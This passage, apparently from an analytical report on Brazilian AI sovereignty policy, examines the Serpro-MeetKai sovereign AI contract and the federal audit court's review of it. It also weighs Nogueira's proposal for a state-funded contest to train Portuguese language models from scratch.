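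It is even harder to draw conclusions about the whole country from one company. Maritaca rents its training computers from Google, so its success is no evidence that Brazil has enough computers of its own. In the final plan, MCTI called the existing infrastructure "insufficient for the development of large-scale AI models". The ministry also pointed to dependence on foreign AI hardware and a serious loss of skilled people to other countries. A strong company can work around all these problems by renting machines abroad and hiring well, without solving them for the country.

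The answer also depends on what "its own AI" means. At the October 2025 hearing, Ana Estela Haddad, a secretary in the health ministry, said that Brazil needed AI conceived by Brazilians, trained on Brazilian data and aimed at Brazilian problems, though not in isolation from the world. Sabiá already comes close to this, so Maritaca could fairly be cited as a success in Haddad's sense. But the PBIA defines sovereignty as national capabilities along the whole production chain, and Sabiá falls well short of that. Under the plan's definition, Maritaca could be cited only for the later stages of training.

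None of this shows that Brazilians couldn't train a competitive model from scratch. Maritaca and WideLabs adapt existing models because it is far cheaper, and neither has much commercial reason to train its own from scratch as long as good open weights are available.

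## How is Brazil trying to get a national model, and what does Maritaca AI propose instead?

If companies have little commercial reason to train a model from scratch, Brazil will get one only if the state pays for it. Under the PBIA, the state had until July 2025 to produce a robust Portuguese model, and it seems to have missed that deadline. Several public bodies have since backed projects of their own, but Nogueira wants the government to run a contest.

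### After the deadline

The plan budgeted R$1.1 billion for national data and a Portuguese model. An April 2025 table on gov.br listed R$500 million of that under FNDCT grants. In October 2025 Luis Fernandes, the acting science minister, gave senators a first progress report on the plan. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), he described R$5.7 billion in credit for companies and R$100 million to connect government databases, partly so that agencies can train models on them. He didn't mention a finished language model. He was skipping slides to save time, but he probably would have mentioned a national model if one were ready.

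IIA-LNCC's *Brazil Debates the Future of Portuguese-Language Artificial Intelligence at Seminar* reports that speakers named two obstacles to Portuguese-language AI, too little suitable text and too few powerful computers. The government's August 2026 package mostly addressed the shortage of computers, but it also included a partnership with China to develop Portuguese-language models, as Sputnik Brasil reported in *Lula anuncia supercomputador no RN e nova fase do plano brasileiro* (2026). LNCC (2026) also lists large, small and specialised language models among the main uses of the Macaíba supercomputer. The ministry's own effort to get a national model therefore depends on a computing centre it announced in August and a supercomputer that still has no supplier.

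A state government and a university have moved faster. Piauí, a state in the north-east, runs a project called SoberanIA. IIA-LNCC, the national laboratory's AI institute, visited it in April 2025 with staff from two federal ministries and described a platform entirely in Portuguese for health, education and security. SoberanIA won a national award in June 2026 as a programme for modernising public services, according to Meio News' *Governo do Piauí conquista prêmio nacional de IA com o programa SoberanIA* (2026). In November, a technology festival in the state opened with a presentation of the SoberanIA model, according to Meio News' *Campus Party Piauí 2026 tem início com apresentação do SoberanIA* (2026). Neither the award nor the presentation shows how good the model is or whose weights it started from.

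The Federal University of Goiás launched Lumi, an open-source Portuguese model, on 28 October 2026. It has 4 billion weights and is small enough to run on modest computers, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Lumi* (2026). Companies can adapt it with their own data, according to Del Carmen's *Universidade brasileira lança IA para reduzir dependência estrangeira* (2026). The university's AI centre will receive R$78 million by 2031, but Borges's *UFG amplia aposta em inteligência artificial* (2026) says the money is for a data centre and a laboratory for self-driving vehicles.

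The label "open source" doesn't show whether Lumi's developers trained it from random weights or adapted someone else's model. If they trained it from random weights, its base model is Brazilian, unlike those of Sabiá and Amazônia IA. Otherwise, all three are adaptations of models developed elsewhere.

### Serpro and MeetKai

To share the risk, Serpro held a public call for a partner to build a national "sovereign AI" platform and sell it jointly. In June 2026 it chose MeetKai Brasil, as Rosso reported in *MeetKai Brasil é escolhida pelo Serpro para desenvolver soluções de IA soberana* (2026). An American company, MeetKai Inc., owns 49.9999% of MeetKai Brasil, and Brazilian partners own the rest. Under the five-year contract of 27 July, Serpro supplies the computers and the sales force, MeetKai develops the language models, and the two share the revenue.

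WideLabs, the runner-up, complained to the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits federal spending. Serpro had given MeetKai 475 points and WideLabs 449. According to *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana* (Queiroz, 2026), the court's auditors found possible irregularities in 75 of the 85 points that MeetKai received for technical capacity. Some of those points were based on certificates in the name of its American parent. Another 20 were for staff whose ties to MeetKai became formal only after the call had opened, and ten were for ISO certification processes with no proof that they had started before then. The court's president, Vital do Rêgo, suspended the contract on 24 September, and the full court confirmed the suspension on 30 September.

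MeetKai appealed. Queiroz (2026) sets out its lawyers' arguments in *MeetKai contesta suspensão de IA soberana e destaca transferência de tecnologia*. The lawyers said that the parent had formally transferred its know-how to the Brazilian company and that Serpro's technical committee had checked the documents. They cited R$100 million of planned private investment and a commitment to give Serpro an irrevocable, royalty-free licence. They also argued that MeetKai would have won without the ten certification points. That is true, but its lead was only 26 points, so losing the 20 staffing points as well would put it four points behind WideLabs.

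The licence matters more for sovereignty than who owns the shares. Serpro can carry on without MeetKai if it has the code and permission to change it. The lawyers said MeetKai had already handed over source code in Portuguese, but Queiroz found no full list of the assets, and the agreement has different terms for MeetKai's existing technology and for what the partners develop together.

On 2 December the court unanimously lifted the suspension, as Correio Braziliense also reported in *TCU libera parceria entre Serpro e MeetKai para criar platafora IA Soberana* (2026). Do Rêgo found that the contract posed no risk of irreversible harm at this stage, because Serpro owes MeetKai no fixed payment and can't sell the platform before a detailed business plan is in force. The plan must include the final architecture, a list of third-party licences and technical validation of the sovereignty controls.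 The decision did not clear the selection, and the inquiry continues, covering possible dependence on foreign models and exposure to the US CLOUD Act. Serpro and MeetKai spend at their own risk. As long as there are no customers, Serpro can leave at no cost and bring in WideLabs.

Bringing in WideLabs would still leave a connection to an American company, Oracle. Queiroz reports in *WideLabs questiona IA soberana do Serpro* that Oracle now sells Amazônia IA through its marketplace and brings in a significant part of WideLabs' business.

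The partnership's finances are also hard to understand. The contract estimates revenue of R$31.4 million over five years, less than a third of what MeetKai plans to invest, and MeetKai would have to share that revenue with Serpro. Either MeetKai expects to earn money elsewhere or at least one of the figures is unreliable.

### Nogueira's case for training from scratch

Nogueira drew up his alternative around May 2026, before Serpro had chosen a partner. The proposal rests on four premises, some of which have held up better than others.

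He expects AI to do a large share of a nation's intellectual work, and this premise looks strong. Brazilian courts may already use language models to draft documents, and São Paulo's court has a tool that runs on Microsoft's OpenAI service. The TCU, now examining whether Serpro's platform is sovereign, has an assistant built on foreign models. In November 2026 Esther Dweck, the minister for public management, said the federal government had more than 300 AI systems running in 78 public bodies and another 600 in development (Queiroz, 2026, *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*).

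Nogueira also warns that foreign suppliers could cut Brazil off. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which was available to only a handful of companies when he wrote. In June, Anthropic released a version to the public with safety restrictions, according to Portal AZ's *Anthropic libera modelo avançado de IA com restrições de segurança* (2026). The example still supports his warning, because Anthropic alone decided when to end the exclusion and on what terms. A cut-off would also do a lot of damage, since the suppliers behind federal services include Amazon's AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei, according to Capital Digital's *Soberania digital*. A national language model would replace only a small part of what they provide.

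The head of NeuralMind, the company behind BERTimbau, mentions dollar prices and changes in usage policy alongside geopolitics as worries in NeoFeed. The first two seem more likely than an embargo, but a company that runs open weights on its own machines already avoids most such problems.

The third premise is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones and may stop appearing. Nogueira cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and writes that the gap is widening, although in his chart's caption he writes only that it "has held". Either way, the gap is a strange reason to train from scratch, because Brazil's first models would lag further behind than DeepSeek's do. If anything, it is a reason to buy from the leading American companies. His case therefore depends on developers no longer releasing open-weight models. So far they still do, and Reflection AI's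 October release added an American source. He expects DeepSeek's backers to want a profit eventually, and he may still be right about the longer run.

His last premise, that private funders won't pay to train a model from scratch, fits what Maritaca and WideLabs have done. MeetKai's R$100 million may be an exception, but so far it is a plan in a legal filing, and the money may not be for training from scratch.

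### The contest

Nogueira proposes that the government pay several laboratories, including Maritaca, to train models from scratch, and drop the weakest after each six-month phase.

| Phase | Teams | Money per team | Total | Most chip-hours a team could rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | R$4 million | R$80 million | 160,000 |
| 2 | 8 | R$12 million | R$96 million | 480,000 |
| 3 | 3 | R$30 million | R$90 million | 1,200,000 |

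The chip-hour costs use his figures of US$5 an hour for an Nvidia B200 and an exchange rate of R$5 to the dollar. The programme would cost R$266 million over 18 months, a little over half of the FNDCT grants for the PBIA's data and language-model action.

Applicants need a formal tie to a Brazilian institution. Foreign companies can also enter if at least half of the project's technical team is Brazilian or has lived in Brazil for two years. Three frontier language models would then score each team on its papers and citations per member, the popularity of its software and open models, and other evidence that it has trained neural networks. Only work from before the end of May 2026 counts, to prevent teams from padding their applications. Nogueira says the frontier consists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the choice of who builds Brazil's national model would probably depend partly on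 scores from American models.

To reach the second phase, each team also has to write a test. DeepSeek V4 must score at least 30 points out of 100 higher on that test than Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, which rules out tests that are far too easy or too hard. The organising committee adds ten public tests, and the eight teams with the highest total across all 30 tests advance. The second phase works the same way with 18 new tests. A team could design its test around its model's strengths, but this would affect only one of its 30 scores, or one of 18 in the second phase.

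Teams keep their code private, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement must be able to reproduce their results. The committee also checks that each team has its own working system and selected its own data. The top two finalists get priority in contracts to supply AI models to Serpro and other federal bodies.

### What the money would buy

Nogueira's first-phase budget assumes 32 chips per team. At US$5 per chip per hour, renting them for six months (about 4,380 hours) costs US$700,800, or R$3.5 million. That leaves about R$500,000 for salaries, data and everything else. Teams may divide the money differently, but a group that needs to hire people would have to rent fewer chips.

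A finalist receives R$46 million (about US$9 million) over the three phases. Nogueira puts the minimum cost of pre-training a frontier model at US$100 million. Even the whole programme's budget, about US$53 million, would cover only about half of that.

It could still produce a useful model. A B200 performs roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, the R$30 million of the last phase buys about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If a fifth of them go into the largest run, as at Maritaca, a finalist could train a model with 13 billion weights, about three times the size of Lumi, on 10 trillion tokens. But most of the text would have to be in other languages, because the corpus that Maritaca's researchers helped produce has only 120 billion Portuguese tokens.

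Nogueira responds to the cost objection by saying he isn't promising a frontier model. He expects first-phase models of a few billion weights, and wants the programme to leave Brazil with people who know how to pre-train a model and the infrastructure to do it. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the link to his premises, because trained engineers don't help a hospital whose supplier cuts it off next year. The engineers would first need far more money to build a replacement, which Nogueira expects to come from private investors and the winning companies' own revenue.

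Serpro may be a small customer. It and MeetKai expect R$31.4 million over five years, or about R$6.3 million a year. That is less than Nogueira's lowest estimate for *adapting* one open-weight model, R$7.75 million. Total federal demand is surely much larger, but the winners would need much of it.

### Twenty teams or one consortium?

According to Nogueira, the alternative being discussed in government is a single consortium of large companies and institutions. He argues that a team without rivals would face no consequences for delay, that partners would struggle to agree on who leads, and that places would go to the best connected, shutting out small groups and newcomers.

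These risks are real, but legal challenges could also delay a contest. Serpro scored its applicants against published criteria and still ended up before the TCU. Nogueira would make his committee's decisions final, but a losing team could presumably still complain to the court, as WideLabs did. The MeetKai suspension lasted about ten weeks, and a similar one would take up more than a third of a six-month phase.

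His template is South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project. By his account, the science ministry there received 15 applications and chose five consortia in August 2025. After the first evaluation, in January 2026, it kept the LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage consortia and dropped those of Naver Cloud and NC AI. Evaluations continue every six months for up to three years. The budget is 213.6 billion won, or about US$160 million, and teams receive most of it as rented chips.

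Nogueira's proposal copies South Korea's elimination rounds but offers much less money per team. South Korea's budget is three times as large and its contest started with a quarter as many teams, so its average budget per starting team is about 12 times as high. The Korean contestants are also consortia, so the contest combines competition with collaboration. Brazil could likewise hold a contest between a few alliances of universities and companies.

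Funding 20 teams is a very good way to spread skills, but if the aim is a model that courts and hospitals would use, the money should go to far fewer. In Nogueira's plan, almost half of it goes to teams that never reach the final. The R$500 million of FNDCT grants for the language-model action is worth exactly US$100 million at his exchange rate. A single team that got all of it and spent nothing on data could just reach the bottom of his range for a frontier model.

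Having 20 teams is less valuable if their code is private, because the 17 that drop out don't have to leave anything for others to use. Nogueira defends private code, saying Maritaca has spent millions on its training system and wouldn't enter if it had to publish it. Yet he encourages first-phase teams to build on OLMo 3, whose American developers published their data and code. Other Brazilian researchers want Brazilian models to be open too, as in the 2025 talk *IA, ética e soberania em código aberto*, on the Tucano family of Portuguese models. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies protect the code they bring and require them to publish what they make with public money.

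Maritaca stands to gain from the rules as drafted, and Nogueira is open about its plan to take part. Scoring per member suits a small team with many publications. The private-code rule protects Maritaca's investment, and the prize is customers it would like to have. Committee members need more than 2,000 recent citations in deep learning, but they don't have to be independent of the contestants, and many of the qualified people have probably worked together. This doesn't make the proposal bad, but someone without a stake in the contest should write the final rules.

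### Autonomy without a national model

Some critics doubt that Brazil needs a national model. Arcuri (2026), in *Como ter soberania digital sem uma IA nacional?*, suggests that ontologies could give the country some autonomy. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. An agency that keeps its knowledge in this form can, in principle, switch models without rebuilding its systems.

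In *Soberania Digital no Brasil*, a discussion paper for the science ministry that gives only his own views, Belli (2026) defines digital sovereignty as the ability to understand, develop and regulate technology, not as self-sufficiency. He wants Brazilian models, preferably open ones, and, like Nogueira, thinks the state should use its purchasing power to create a market for them. He also warns that ministries, universities and computing centres work separately, with no authority to coordinate them, a description that fits the projects in Piauí, Goiás, Rio and Serpro well.

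Serpro seems comfortable with partial dependence. The theme of its AI conference in November was sovereign AI. In *Serpro debate soberania em inteligência artificial e os desafios da autonomia tecnológica*, Lobato (2026) described the challenge as reducing dependence without necessarily giving up foreign suppliers. That could mean keeping several suppliers and running downloaded open weights on public machines, which is much cheaper than training from scratch and protects against the loss of any one company. However, this approach doesn't provide new models if developers stop releasing them.

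Nogueira's best answer is that even a model behind the frontier would give Brazil more leverage in negotiations with a supplier. This works only if the supplier believes Brazil would switch to that model. For now, a threat to switch to downloaded DeepSeek weights is at least as credible, and Brazil doesn't have to pay to train them.

The government doesn't appear to have answered Nogueira publicly. Its August package included machines and a Chinese partnership but did not include a contest. The two approaches could be combined, since the government says it wants companies and universities to train their own models on the new infrastructure. The Macaíba supplier has to lend 5% of the machine's capacity in advance. If the machine's 7,200 petaflops are at 16-bit precision, the most generous reading, that loan would provide as much computing power as the chips of five first-phase teams.
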